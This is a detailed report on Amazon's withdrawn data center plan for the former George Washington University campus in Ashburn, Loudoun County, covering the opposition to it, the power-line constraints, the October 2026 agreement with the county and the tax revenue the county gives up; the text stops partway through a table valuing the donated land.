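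*Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus* (Alnwick, 2026) mentions the prospect of "a lengthy legal battle." Amazon's agreement to withdraw the plan, which included a waiver of legal action, ended that prospect for the campus but did not settle whether Miller was right. Another owner with Route 28 protection who has not made Amazon's promises could file a similar plan and make the same argument.

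## The objections to the site and its lack of power lines

While Amazon's plan remained a by-right application, its opponents could not vote it down and could only make it harder, slower or more embarrassing to carry out.

### Who opposed the plan

Supervisor Juli Briskman had the most formal power. Her Algonkian District includes the campus, she has one of the board's nine votes, and she can put proposals before the other supervisors. According to Blue Ridge Leader, she planned to ask at the April 7 meeting that staff study and publish the likely effects of data centers on the site, including how much power they would need. After Amazon filed its plan in July, she promised to "use every tool available" against it. Baxtel, a data center directory, reports that she was also pushing for a countywide moratorium.

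Briskman has opposed rezonings for new data centers throughout the county since she took office in 2020, so her opposition is weak evidence that this site was worse than others. Buddy Rizer's opposition is much stronger evidence. JoJack credits him with bringing the industry to Loudoun and mentions his nickname, the "godfather of data centers." In the WTOP interview in which he opposed Amazon's plan, he also said data centers had been "a godsend" for the county financially.

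As a county employee, Rizer had no vote, but he could ask the zoning administrator for a ruling, as he did in July, and bargain with Amazon. He told WTOP that the county would keep working with Amazon on "options that could work for both of us" without data centers on the campus. Amazon owned more than 20 other parcels in Loudoun, so it had good reason to stay on friendly terms with him.

Residents had no hearing on the site plan. Some complained to reporters, as in WTOP News' *‘Concrete jungle’* (August 2026), and others spoke at board meetings about the county's wider data center rules. Michelle Jurgens, who lives near the campus, said people were already looking to sell their property and that she and her husband had thought about it, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*.

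It's hard to tell how many people felt this way. Press accounts of the campus dispute give no attendance figures for residents' meetings and mention no petition. One online petition from Ashburn, *Stop the data center development in Ashburn Village*, opposes a different project. In June, three state senators held a public meeting where one of them, Danica Roem, called for an end to "reckless data center sprawl." But the speaker WTOP News (2026) quotes had driven in from Spotsylvania County to describe the data centers there. The meeting is evidence of anger at the industry across the region, but it provides little evidence about this site.

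Students and faculty had the least influence, because GW sold the land before they found out. GW asked for their views afterward, but the questions GW Today answered for them were about the move.

More than 300 people came to the June town hall on the move, a high turnout for a campus that Baxtel says has about 850 faculty and staff. The turnout is evidence of worry about jobs and offices, but there is little sign that the staff organized against data centers as such. The closest thing to a debate on the subject was a March 4 event where researchers from GW and nearby George Mason University presented work on data centers' energy use, water demands and health effects, according to the GW Alliance for Sustainable Future's *Exploring the Health and Sustainability Impacts of Data Centers* (2026). The event took place two days after the GW Hatchet named Amazon as the buyer, but this was probably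 a coincidence, since the organizers would have needed longer than that to arrange it.

### Homes, noise and water

Walter-Warner (2026) reports that the campus borders established neighborhoods and that townhomes stand across the street from the School of Nursing. Rizer gave "proximity to houses" as one of his reasons for opposing the plan. The published accounts don't give the distance from the planned buildings to the nearest home. That matters more than the distance from the edge of the campus, because on 122 acres Amazon could have left a wide gap on some sides.

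But the neighbors could not be sure of getting one. If Amazon was right that the 1972 ordinance governed the campus, it could probably have ignored any stricter setbacks the county had written since.

Noise was the main reason the distance mattered. Data centers hum because fans and chillers run day and night to remove heat, and backup generators add noise when operators test them. When Loudoun's supervisors adopted design standards for data centers in 2014, they left out rules on noise testing and large setbacks that residents had asked for, according to Murph.

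Amazon had faced noise complaints elsewhere in Northern Virginia. Residents of Great Oak, a neighborhood in Manassas, reported constant buzzing from 400 rooftop fans on four nearby Amazon data centers. Amazon replaced the fans in 2023, according to Semafor's *NIMBYism hits US AI infrastructure buildout*. Dale Browne, who led the homeowners association at the time, put the cost at roughly $40 million, or about $100,000 per fan. Amazon would not confirm the details but said residents agreed the noise had decreased.

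Both sides could have cited Great Oak. Four Amazon buildings there, the same number as in the Ashburn plan, made life unpleasant for people living nearby, but Amazon spent a lot of money to fix the problem after complaints. A special exception would have let Loudoun's supervisors set noise limits in advance, which they could not do with a by-right plan.

There is less evidence about water use. Walter-Warner reports that some large data centers use up to 5 million gallons a day, about what 50,000 people use at home, at 100 gallons each. That is at the upper end for the industry, and consumption varies widely with the cooling system. Many data centers recirculate their cooling water or use outside air for much of the year. Press reports on the Ashburn plan give neither a cooling design nor a water figure, so it's impossible to say whether the data centers would have used anywhere near that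 much.

Briskman also raised concerns about water, pointing out that the site is close to Bles Park and to the Potomac River, a source of drinking water for the region. Blue Ridge Leader does not report what harm she had in mind. Construction runoff and spilled generator fuel are risks near a river, but state and local rules on both apply to by-right projects too.

The plan would have replaced academic buildings with four data centers and three multi-story garages. But people who complained about the look of data centers mostly objected to how many there were. Sherri Turkol, a Virginia resident, told FOX 5 DC after the sale, "I call them mushrooms because they just keep popping up everywhere."

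Amazon's public replies before October didn't address these objections individually. In March it promised community input and coordination with local leaders, and in August it said it looked forward to working with "community stakeholders." Kevin Miller, the AWS vice president for global data centers, told Semafor that the company builds residents' feedback into its designs, but he was talking about its data centers in general. Without distances, noise limits or a cooling plan, the neighbors could not judge whether Amazon could address their objections.

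Much of what the residents feared would also have been true of the same four buildings anywhere else in the county. Several worried about the power grid and their electric bills. Virginia utilities recover the cost of new infrastructure from their customers, as Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulator Approves Electricity Transmission Line and Towers in Alexandria* notes, so moving the project to an industrial park beside Dulles Airport would have done little to lower anyone's bill. The project would have used a similar amount of water there, but the noise and the view would have bothered far fewer people.

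### Route 7 and the other uses for the land

Rizer's main objection was to the location. He told WTOP that the county had spent two decades trying to keep data centers away from Route 7 and that the board had never envisioned them on the campus. His department asked for a formal ban along the highway in 2022, four years before Amazon bought the land, which supports his account of the county's intentions.

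The policy had not fully worked, however. *Lansdowne Conservancy v. State Corporation Commission*, a Supreme Court of Virginia opinion (Chafin, 2026), describes Lansdowne, a community on Route 7, as a mix of homes, businesses and data centers. Amazon could fairly have answered that the county had discouraged data centers there but never prohibited them. It did not make that argument in any of its statements in the press, perhaps because doing so would have sounded like a threat to sue.

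Briskman and Rizer also objected that the data centers would take land that could be used for other purposes. Briskman called the site "a generational opportunity for education, research, housing and other forms of economic development." Rizer would have preferred to keep higher education there. Failing that, he suggested research and development, or a mixed-use project like the successful One Loudoun across Route 7.

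This objection is stronger for housing and research than for education. GW had decided to leave, so its classes would have gone whatever the buyer built. But large sites with roads, next to a busy mixed-use center, are hard to find in eastern Loudoun, and data centers can operate in places where few people would want to live. Rizer's argument therefore holds even for someone who thinks the county should keep building data centers.

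Amazon responded that its investments in Loudoun County supported an average of 10,200 full-time-equivalent jobs a year and had helped pay for schools and infrastructure. Those figures cover all its business in the county. They are a good reason for the county to want Amazon, but they don't show that data centers were the best use of this land.

### Why the campus lacked the power

Finally, Rizer told WTOP that the land had none of the electrical infrastructure that data centers need, although Dominion Energy, the region's main electric utility, was planning a high-voltage line along Route 7.

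The campus has electricity for its research labs and, according to Baxtel, the university's main data center, but a commercial cloud campus needs far more. A new data center of 200,000 square feet commonly draws roughly 30 to 60 megawatts. At that rate, Amazon's four buildings would have needed roughly 120 to 240 megawatts, which is as much as tens of thousands of homes use and more than the lines serving a college campus can carry.

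Getting so much power to a new site takes several steps:

1. The developer asks Dominion for a certain amount of power by a certain date. Dominion has to serve customers in its territory, but it can make them wait until the grid can carry the load. Its engineers work with PJM Interconnection, which coordinates the grid across 13 states and the District of Columbia, to model which lines and transformers would overload.
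2. The developer signs a series of contracts with Dominion. The first authorizes engineering work. The second authorizes construction, and the developer must reimburse Dominion if it then backs out. In the third, the developer commits to buying electricity.
3. Dominion finds a place for a substation, usually on or beside the data center's land, and seeks local approval for it.
4. If the substation needs a new transmission line, Dominion applies to the State Corporation Commission, Virginia's utility regulator. The commission decides whether the line is necessary and where it will run.
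5. Dominion builds the substation and the line, and connects the data center.

The third step gave Loudoun another way to stop Amazon, because the supervisors have authority over substations, though not over transmission lines (All Virginia News, *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3*, 2026). Even if staff had approved the four buildings by-right, the project would probably have needed the board's vote for a substation. Substations used to be fairly routine, according to *Powering Data Center Growth* (2026), a review of Northern Virginia's rules by the law firm Venable. But Fairfax County has tightened its requirements, and Loudoun is working on new standards that Venable expects to cover substations too.

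A case in neighboring Fairfax County shows how late a project can fail. Dominion wanted to serve a proposed data center with a new line and a substation on a former office campus off Edsall Road. The state approved the line, but the county's Planning Commission rejected the substation on December 3, 2026. *Edsall Road substation denied by Fairfax County Planning Commission* (Woolsey, 2026) quotes a remark that the surrounding community had changed and was now "largely residential." According to McCaffrey (2025), the commission decides this type of case itself rather than advising the elected Board of Supervisors. The applicant can still appeal to the board.

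### The line along Route 7

The line Rizer mentioned is almost certainly Dominion Energy's Aspen–Golden project, about nine miles of 500-kilovolt and 230-kilovolt lines that run partly beside Route 7. It is part of a loop of new lines around Ashburn that Dominion calls the Loudoun Reliability Loop. In PJM's models, 21 pieces of equipment would exceed their capacity without Aspen–Golden, starting in the summer of 2028, so Dominion aimed to finish it by June 1 of that year.

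Loudoun County did not dispute in principle that Dominion could bring power into the area, but it wanted three miles of the line underground. Its plan would have cost about $1.1 billion, $423 million more than Dominion's overhead design. The State Corporation Commission doubted that Dominion could bury the line in time, partly because of hard diabase rock along the route. A hearing examiner also noted that nobody in the United States had built an underground project of this scope. The Supreme Court of Virginia upheld the overhead line on February 19, 2026, eight days before GW closed its sale to Amazon.

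The ruling weakened the county's case for keeping Route 7 free of data centers, since steel towers up to 195 feet tall would now stand along part of the road. It also made the campus more attractive to a data center company. But to get power from the high-voltage line, Amazon would still have needed a substation and a connection. Neither Dominion's project page nor the court's opinion lists the campus among the places the line would serve.

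Dominion's other recent projects in the area indicate how long such work takes. Apollo–Twin Creeks is the best comparison for the campus because it consists of short 230-kilovolt lines and several substations, which will serve three data center customers, among other purposes.

| Project | Application to the state | State approval | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars–Wishing Star | October 2022 | April 2023 | Summer 2026 |
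| Aspen–Golden | March 2024 | February 2025 | June 2028 |
| Apollo–Twin Creeks | March 2024 | February 2025 | September 2028 |

The projects take roughly four years from application to completion, including a year or less for state approval. Preparation before the application adds more time. Dominion first met with a community group about the loop in July 2022, 20 months before it applied to build Aspen–Golden.

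Disputes over the route can also cause delays. The state commission approved Golden–Mars, the loop's final segment, as an overhead line in April 2026, according to News From The States. But the commission's preferred route crossed land near two Ashburn schools. The school board would not consent, so the commission had to authorize a different route on June 29, Blue Ridge Leader reports.

### The queue and the turbines in Sterling

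The wait involves more than construction time, because Dominion has promised power to a very large number of data centers. *Virginia is for … data centers?* (OPB, 2025) reported that the company had contracts for 40 gigawatts, nearly three times the state's maximum power production. This is more likely the total demand of data centers at every stage of contracting than the generating capacity Dominion must build, as OPB describes it. Many of those data centers have only authorized engineering and may never open, so the number exaggerates what Dominion will have to supply, but each of them is in the queue for power.

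Vantage Data Centers learned that Dominion could not supply power to its campus on Glenn Drive in Sterling, a few miles from Ashburn, until 2040. Vantage opened the campus anyway and generated its own electricity with natural gas turbines, which run around the clock. Residents have complained for months about emissions and a constant high-pitched noise. A neighbor named Pirio told Murph about the hum from a data center only a few yards away. Vantage had invited the public to a local brewery in October 2022 to discuss the project.

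Dominion's proposed Golden substation, also in Sterling, gave the supervisors some leverage over this problem. Piedmont Environmental Council's *Golden to Mars Project Timeline* shows that the Aspen–Golden and Golden–Mars lines meet there, just west of Route 28. The Planning Commission recommended approval in July 2026. On September 1, the supervisors voted 5-4 to wait until December. Koran Saines, the supervisor for Sterling, made the motion because he wanted a better design.

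Dominion and Vantage then reached an understanding that Dominion would connect the Vantage campus in about two years, 12 years ahead of schedule, and the turbines would be removed. On October 20, the day Amazon agreed to withdraw its Ashburn plan, the supervisors moved the substation vote up to November 5. They approved the substation 6-3, with Briskman, board chair Phyllis Randall and Laura TeKrony opposed. Saines said that relief for Vantage's neighbors 12 years early was "something I cannot ignore."

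Opponents questioned whether anyone had adequately documented the promised benefits, All Virginia News reports. They also argued that approving the substation could undermine the county's legal challenge to the Golden–Mars line. Supporters said eastern Loudoun needed the substation for reliable power regardless of what happened at Vantage.

If Dominion can keep its promise, it could physically have connected the campus before 2040. Vantage would have waited until then under Dominion's existing plans and priorities, which changed once Dominion needed votes. The published accounts don't explain how Dominion found the capacity or whether another customer will now wait longer.

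### Whether power could have reached the campus by 2031

GW could stay on the campus until early 2031, and Amazon had said it would not start building before the university left. A data center takes a year or two to build, so Amazon would have needed full power around 2032 or 2033. If GW had left early, Amazon would have needed power sooner.

Judging by Apollo–Twin Creeks alone, that was feasible. Amazon filed its site plan in July 2026, and four and a half years from then is January 2031. Adding 20 months of preparation gives the autumn of 2032. Amazon would have had a reasonable chance, though a dispute over the route or the substation could easily have used up the remaining time.

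The queue for power was the bigger obstacle. If Dominion had given Amazon a date like the one it first gave Vantage, the campus would have had no power until 2040 or later. Amazon may have been in a better position, since it has long been a major Dominion customer and could have requested power before it bought the land. The press accounts don't report whether Amazon had requested power, signed a contract or received a date.

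The power shortage may also have reduced what it cost Amazon to give GW five years without rent. The concession was expensive if Amazon could otherwise have built at once, but if it would have spent most of that time waiting for electricity anyway, letting the university stay was a sensible use of the land in the meantime.

Amazon could have avoided the queue by running gas turbines, as Vantage did, though it would have needed state air permits. Townhome residents would then have faced a power plant as well as data centers, and the supervisors had already spent months hearing from the neighbors of one such site. Amazon could instead have asked the supervisors to approve a substation. But an offer to remove turbines had persuaded Saines in Sterling, and Amazon could not have made the same offer in Ashburn because there were no turbines there.

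## What Amazon and the county agreed in October 2026

Amazon gave up its data center plan on October 20, 12 weeks after filing it. By then the county's zoning administrator had rejected the argument that the data centers could be built without a vote. Amazon had appealed an unfavorable zoning ruling in Warrenton the year before, but this time it negotiated with Loudoun County.

### The talks

Williams reports that Phyllis Randall, who chairs the Board of Supervisors, said she, the county administrator and the county attorney had met with Amazon "over the past weeks" to find another use for the campus. The administrator heads the staff who handle site plans and rezonings, and the attorney would have had to defend the county if Amazon had sued. The remarks Williams quotes do not mention Juli Briskman, whose district includes the campus, or Buddy Rizer, the economic development director, who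 had opposed the project since March.

Joshua Weissman of AWS said his team had approached Randall. That suggests Amazon no longer thought the site plan was worth fighting for. Amazon also knew the county would listen, since Rizer had said in March he wanted to work out an alternative.

Randall was also under some public pressure while the talks were presumably under way. On October 15, five days before the announcement, All Virginia News' *David Reid Responds to Phyllis Randall on Data Center Responsibilities* (2026) described an op-ed by Reid, a Democratic member of Virginia's House of Delegates. Randall, also a Democrat, had been defending herself by attributing the county's data center troubles to the state legislature and to an unelected official from 26 years earlier. That official is almost certainly the zoning administrator who ruled in 2000 that data centers counted as offices, and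 Amazon was relying on that ruling. Reid objected that Randall was blurring the state's responsibilities with the county's.

She announced the deal at a press conference on Tuesday, October 20, with Weissman beside her, and called it "Project Potomac Promise." Neither Williams nor Potomac Local News mentions a vote by the other eight supervisors.

### What Amazon promised

Amazon will withdraw the site plan, which ends the staff's review of the four data centers and three garages. The withdrawal alone would do little to prevent data centers on the site, because an owner who withdraws a plan can usually file another.

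Randall said Amazon would "forego any legal action to realize data center development on this site," a promise that makes the withdrawal harder to reverse. If Amazon filed the same plan again, county staff would presumably reject it under the zoning administrator's July opinion, and the company would have given up its means of contesting the rejection. But the promise covers only "this site," so Amazon could still argue that data centers are offices if it proposed them elsewhere in the county.

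Chowdhury (2026), in *Amazon walks away from $427 million Virginia data center deal*, writes that Amazon must "drop" legal action, which suggests that a lawsuit was pending. Randall's word, "forego," is the better guide, and Chowdhury's article does not identify a case. Amazon might have had an appeal of the July opinion under way, since the deadline to file one was about August 29. If it did not appeal by then, it had already lost one of its legal options and gave up less by making the promise.

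The county will also receive about 25 acres along Route 7, roughly a fifth of the campus, for a community arts center and an indoor sports and recreation facility. The land's stated market value is about $65 million, according to *Amazon abandons $427 million data center plan and pledges land donations* (Hong, 2026). The reported terms include no money to build the two facilities.

Amazon will pay $5 million into the Loudoun County Affordable Housing Trust Fund. Hong describes the money as a contribution to the county's affordable housing efforts in general, so it may not pay for any homes on the campus.

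Finally, Amazon will apply to rezone the remaining land, about 97 acres, for mixed-use development, mainly housing. Potomac Local News, citing WTOP, reports that it would include market-rate and "attainable" homes. Local governments use "attainable" for housing that middle-income households can afford, though the income limits vary. Neither Hong nor Potomac Local News gives the number of homes or the share that would be attainable. At 10 to 20 homes an acre, a common range for a mix of townhouses and low apartment buildings, 97 acres would hold roughly 1,000 to 2,000 homes. The number would be lower if shops, offices and parks took up much of the land.

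Weissman also told Hong that Loudoun would be "a focus" of Built Together, an Amazon program that includes help with community college tuition and money for local projects. Amazon had announced the program a few weeks earlier, and Hong does not list it among the terms of the deal.

### Which land Amazon will rezone

Williams reports that the 25 donated acres will be zoned for mixed-use development, while Hong and Potomac Local News say this of the rest of the campus. Tom's Hardware, relying on The Washington Post, says Amazon will use most of the 122 acres for mixed-use and residential development. That fits Hong and Potomac Local News's account, since the 97 acres left after the donation are about 80% of the campus.

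The second version is almost certainly right about the housing, because Amazon is giving up the 25 acres for public buildings. But Williams may be right about the zoning. The arts center and the sports building may also need new zoning, and a mixed-use district can contain public buildings as well as homes, so one application could cover the whole campus.

### Why the new zoning district matters

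The new district would prohibit data centers even by special exception, according to Potomac Local News. To build one, an owner would first have to get the land rezoned again. Under the 2023 rule that Briskman cited in March, according to Commercial Property Executive, an owner could still ask the supervisors for a special exception.

The difference is smaller than it sounds, since a later board could approve either request with the same five votes. A rezoning would benefit the county more by removing the campus from the 1972 ordinance, which would end the argument for by-right data centers there.

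The old ordinance applies until the board approves the rezoning. The rezoning is therefore Amazon's most important promise for keeping data centers off the land permanently, and it will take the longest to carry out.

### What Amazon still owns

Amazon paid $427 million for the land, and building four data centers would have cost far more. But Chowdhury's headline says Amazon walked away from a "$427 million Virginia data center deal," and the article calls the data centers a "$427 million project." Amazon bought the campus in February and filed the site plan in July, although Hong writes that it signed an application for the data centers in February.

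George Washington University's *Campus Transition* page confirms that Amazon completed the purchase. Amazon could not donate 25 acres or apply to rezone the rest under the October deal unless it owned the land.

After the donation, Amazon will have about 97 acres in a part of the county where large sites are scarce. It could hire a developer to build the homes, form a partnership with one and keep a share, or sell the land once the board has rezoned it. A sale seems most likely, because Amazon Data Services is a cloud computing subsidiary with no obvious reason to become a residential landlord. That would be the reverse of what happened with the Devlin land in Prince William County, where the homebuilder Stanley Martin got the land rezoned and sold its site to a data center company.

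Amazon could also build nothing for several years. Once the university leaves, it could rent out the existing buildings as offices or laboratories. The reported terms set no deadline for building homes.

### How binding the promises are

Hong and the other reporters call the deal an agreement, but neither Williams nor Potomac Local News mentions a signed document. Whether one exists matters because courts generally won't enforce a promise to transfer land unless it is in writing and signed. They also usually won't enforce a promise to give something away for nothing, but the county could argue that Amazon got something in return, because the county agreed to fast-track the rezoning.

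The terms also take effect in different ways:

| Promise | What would complete it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the site plan | A notice from Amazon to county staff | Amazon or a later owner files a new plan |
| Take no legal action | A signed waiver | The waiver may not bind a later owner |
| Donate 25 acres | A deed that the county accepts | The two sides disagree about timing or conditions |
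| Pay $5 million | The payment itself | Amazon waits for the rezoning before it pays |
| Rezone the rest | A vote of the board after public hearings | Amazon withdraws the application or the board refuses it |

Randall can't complete the deal for the county on her own. She has one of the board's nine votes, and Virginia law makes a deed to a county invalid until the county accepts it. The board also can't promise in advance to approve the rezoning, because it has to hold hearings first, but it can promise to move quickly.

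One way Amazon could make its promises more secure is a restrictive covenant, a limit on land use that the owner records alongside the deed. A covenant against data centers could take effect at once and bind later buyers of the campus. Neither Williams nor Potomac Local News mentions one.

The other is a proffer, a written commitment that an owner in Virginia attaches to a rezoning application. If the board approves the rezoning, the proffer becomes part of the zoning and binds later owners until the board changes it. Amazon could proffer the share of attainable homes, for example, or the roads it would build. It could proffer the 25 acres too, but then the county would have no right to them until the board voted. Randall seems to expect the land sooner, because she talked about working on the public buildings while the rezoning was still under way.

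Two weeks earlier, Amazon had reached an agreement with another Virginia county that was clearer about the parties' legal rights. *King George reaches data center campus deal with Amazon* (Scott, 2026) reports that King George County, east of Fredericksburg, recognized the company's vested rights to redevelop a former coal power plant as part of a $6 billion data center campus. Amazon could point to that statement if King George later tried to stop the project. In Loudoun, Amazon agreed not to sue, but in the reported remarks neither side conceded anything about whether Amazon had a legal right to build.

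Amazon's other business in the county may be a stronger guarantee than any of this, because the company will need the board's votes for some of what it wants to build on its other land in Loudoun, including substations. Weissman made these promises in public, standing next to Randall. Amazon could save this one site by breaking them, but it would risk trouble with the board over many others.

### If the rezoning fails or Amazon sells first

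The rezoning could fail because Amazon never applies or withdraws its application, or because the board rejects it. In each case the campus would remain under the 1972 ordinance, possibly until its protection expires in 2037. Anyone not bound by Amazon's promise could still make the by-right argument that JoJack described in August.

It's unclear whether Amazon would still be bound if the supervisors themselves refused the rezoning. Amazon could argue that it gave up data centers in exchange for a fair chance to build something else, and that the county had not kept its side. A careful written agreement would cover that case. Without one, the county would have to rely on Randall's description, in which Amazon gives up the application and the legal action regardless of the rezoning.

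The supervisors can reject the housing plan, but that would keep the zoning that gave Amazon its argument. So even a supervisor who thinks the plan has too many homes or too little attainable housing has a good reason to vote for it, and Amazon will know this when it negotiates the details.

A sale before the rezoning would be riskier for the county. Amazon's promise not to sue applies only to Amazon unless the company records it against the land or makes the buyer take it on. A data center developer could buy the campus, file a site plan and challenge the July opinion. This is unlikely, because the developer would face the same officials and lack of power lines, and Amazon would be badly embarrassed. But a covenant would rule it out, and Amazon would give up very little by agreeing to one if the company means what it has said.

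Randall said her goal was to "disallow data centers or infrastructure that could support data centers." The reported terms mention only data centers, and a substation on the campus could serve data centers elsewhere along Route 7. But the supervisors already have a say over substations, so they don't need a promise from Amazon to keep one out.

### The remaining steps

Neither Williams nor Potomac Local News gives a date for the application or for the transfer of the land. Going by what Randall said and how rezonings work in Loudoun, most of the deal still has to happen:

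1. The county holds public meetings where residents can say what they want on the site.
2. Amazon files the rezoning application, with drawings and any proffers. Staff review it and usually ask for changes.
3. The Planning Commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation.
4. The Board of Supervisors holds its own hearing and votes.
5. The university moves out, and builders start on the land it has been using.

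The county can work on the donated land in the meantime. Randall told reporters that the county would "probably" focus first on the indoor sports arena, then said in the same sentence that it would focus first on the arts center. She seems to have meant that both would come before the housing. How soon they could open depends partly on whether the university is using buildings on the 25 acres, because the county may have to wait for it to leave.

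Randall expects the rezoning to take about a year, even on the fast track. State law generally gives a board 12 months to decide on an application unless the applicant agrees to wait longer. Applicants often agree, because the board is likely to reject an unfinished plan. The fast track may therefore mean only that Loudoun will decide within the normal limit.

Loudoun elects all nine supervisors in November 2027. If Amazon filed an application around the end of 2026, it would come up for a vote near the election. If the vote were delayed, a new board whose members had no part in the deal would decide.

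The university's right to stay for up to five years comes from the sale of the campus, although Williams writes that the October agreement "also allows" it. The university describes this right on its transition page as a critical part of the sale negotiations. Amazon and the county could not have taken it away in October. The university does not plan to move its larger units before the summer of 2028, so construction on the occupied parts of the campus is unlikely before then. Homes could be built on open land earlier if the university's agreement with Amazon allows it.

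### The reasons each side gave

Randall presented the deal as the result of "collaborative, respectful conversations" and said little about why Amazon had changed its mind. Weissman, who lives in Loudoun, said Amazon had never decided that the data centers were a bad idea. He said the company had listened to the community and concluded that dropping the plan was the right thing to do.

His explanation is incomplete. County officials had opposed data centers on the campus since March, as WTOP reported at the time, but Amazon filed its plan anyway. It could still hope then that staff would approve the buildings without a vote. The main change after the filing was the zoning administrator's opinion, which left Amazon with either a long appeal or a request for permission from supervisors who did not want the project.

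Public opposition still mattered because it left Amazon little chance of winning a vote if the by-right argument failed. It also made a victory in court less attractive, because Amazon would have been building beside people who had fought it for years, in a county where it wanted to keep building. Weissman did not say that Amazon had changed its mind about data centers in general, and Chowdhury also sees the decision as the outcome of local negotiations rather than a retreat from the company's wider strategy.

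Potomac Local News and Williams quote no critics of the deal. Reid's op-ed appeared before the announcement and was about who had allowed data centers to spread. Briskman's promise to fight "every step of the way," which Chowdhury quotes, was about the data centers. Briskman had listed housing among the better uses for the site, and the plan is also close to one of Rizer's suggestions, a mixed-use project like One Loudoun.

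The agreement is still open to criticism. County officials had objected that the university sold the campus without talking to them, and Randall then negotiated its future in private. She had more reason for privacy than the university, since officials seldom discuss a possible lawsuit in public, but residents won't be asked for their views until the main use of the land has largely been chosen. Some of those who opposed the data centers may also dislike the traffic and crowded schools that a thousand or more new homes could bring. Unlike the site plan, the rezoning will include two public hearings where they can object.

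## What the county gains and gives up in money

Loudoun County gave up the taxes that four data centers would have paid every year from the early 2030s when it accepted Amazon's offer. In return it gets land, $5 million and new homes, whose residents will pay taxes but also need schools. On money alone, the county probably loses more than it gains, but the difference is small next to the taxes the data center industry already pays.

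### How the county taxes a data center

Loudoun charges real estate tax on a data center's land and building, at $0.805 per $100 of assessed value. It also charges personal property tax on the computers, as Virginia counties do on business equipment and cars. That rate is $4.15 per $100, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. Servers therefore bring in about five times as much tax as buildings of the same assessed value.

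Servers lose their taxable value quickly. Each year a company declares the equipment it had in the county on January 1 and what it originally cost. The county taxes a percentage of that cost, and the percentage falls as the equipment ages. If the county assessed a $10,000 server at 50% of its cost in the first year and 20% in the fourth, the tax would fall from about $208 to $83. Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1* reports that the county lengthened the schedule for data center computers in 2026. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's research commission, found in 2024 that companies typically replace these computers every five years, and the decline starts over with the new equipment.

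Some machinery can fall under either tax, depending on who owns the building. When a company owns its data center, the county assesses the chillers, backup batteries and generators as part of the real estate, according to *Taxation of Data Centers*, by two Loudoun tax officials (Williams and Rivard 2023). When a company rents an empty shell and fits it out, the same machines count as personal property. Amazon owned the campus, so it would presumably have paid the lower real estate rate on its cooling and backup power equipment.

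### What the 39% measures

Data centers paid about $1.2 billion in these two taxes in fiscal 2026, which ended in June. Hong's claim that this is 39% of the county's "overall budget" can't be right, because it implies a budget of about $3.1 billion. The budget proposed for that year was $4.7 billion, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025).

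The same article quotes county administrator Tim Hemstreet as saying that data centers generate 38% of "all general fund revenues." The general fund is the county's main account for day-to-day spending. Rizer (2025), in *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*, uses the same measure. The 39% is almost certainly an update of the 38%. As a share of the whole budget, the figure would be about 26%.

*FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a presentation by the civic group Loudoun Coalition, gives data centers' share of the county's local tax revenue as 45%. The percentage would be lower if the total included state aid and the county's other income. Data center tax revenue has grown fast. Loudoun's estimate for fiscal 2025 was about $895 million, according to WTOP's *Prince William County's data center tax revenue jumps nearly 70%*.

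JoJack reports that Amazon says it paid more than $2.1 billion in property taxes and fees in Loudoun County from 2016 through 2025. That total covers all of Amazon's property in the county and averages more than $210 million a year. Recent payments were probably well above that average, because the industry was much smaller in 2016.

### The tax cuts that Rizer credits to data centers

Loudoun's real estate tax rate fell 37%, from $1.285 per $100 of property value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026. Rizer told WTOP that data centers had let the county lower the rate "by 48 cents on the dollar," meaning 48 cents per $100. He puts the saving at $3,531 a year for a home assessed at the average of $735,800. He also credits data centers with a cut of more than a dollar per $100 in the car tax rate.

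The $3,531 probably overstates what data centers did for homeowners. Home values have risen a lot since 2012, and when property values rise, a county can lower its tax rate and still collect as much as before.

A comparison with neighboring counties avoids that problem. *Loudoun's Evolution* (Rizer, 2026) lists a tax rate of $1.155 in Fairfax County and $0.981 in Prince William County. The owner of a $760,000 home, the median sale price in Loudoun in February 2026, would pay about $6,100 a year in Loudoun and $8,800 in Fairfax, roughly $2,700 more. Data centers may not explain all of that difference either, since the counties also differ in what they spend, but it's a large benefit for households with no connection to the industry.

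### What the four buildings would have paid

Dividing $1.2 billion by the county's 56.5 million square feet of data centers gives about $21 per square foot a year. At that rate, Amazon's 800,000 square feet would have yielded about $17 million a year.

In Rizer's slides, the average assessed value of a data center is $858 per square foot, which works out to about $7 per square foot in real estate tax. The other $14 or so must come mostly from equipment. So roughly $5.5 million of the $17 million depends on the buildings, and the rest mostly on the equipment Amazon would have installed.

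With AI hardware, the total could have been much higher. AI servers commonly cost $25 million or more per megawatt of power, so filling the campus at 120 megawatts, the low end of the likely range, might have required $3 billion of servers. JLARC calculated that $150 million of computer equipment would bring a Virginia county between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years, depending on the county. At the top of that range, $3 billion of servers would bring in about $43 million a year. Loudoun's yield may be somewhat lower, but the campus could plausibly have brought in twice the $17 million.

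There are also reasons to expect less:

- If the plan's total floor space was 400,000 square feet, the figure Roth gives, the estimate falls to $8.5 million.
- Amazon designs some of its own AI chips, which probably cost it less than buying them, and the tax is based on cost.
- Rebates from suppliers can reduce that cost too. A large company claimed some in Loudoun as assets with negative value, according to Williams and Rivard, and the state's tax commissioner decided that rebates could count if they met certain criteria.
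- Amazon might have built the same capacity on other land it owns in Loudoun. It still might, and in that case the county loses little or nothing.

The county would also have waited years for the money. Construction would not have started until the university left, possibly in 2031. JLARC found that a single data center takes 12 to 18 months to build and a whole campus can take five years or more. The county would have been unlikely to collect a full year's tax before 2033.

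Replacing $17 million through the real estate tax would cost the owner of a $760,000 home only about $50 a year. The county puts $29 million into its housing fund, which comes from cigarette taxes and one cent of the real estate tax rate. One cent raises somewhat less than $29 million, so raising $17 million would take a bit more than half a cent.

The sale itself may already have brought the county some tax, because Virginia's general exemption for land that nonprofit colleges use for teaching may not cover land Amazon owns. At the campus's market value of $207 million, as reported by The Real Deal, real estate tax would be about $1.7 million a year. It is unclear from press accounts whether Amazon is paying it while the university remains.

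### What the gifts are worth

The 25 acres that Amazon will give the county have a stated value of $65 million, or $2.6 million an acre. Amazon paid about $3.5 million an acre for the campus. The county's own valuation was lower than either.

| Basis for the value | Per acre | 25 acres |
|---|---|---|
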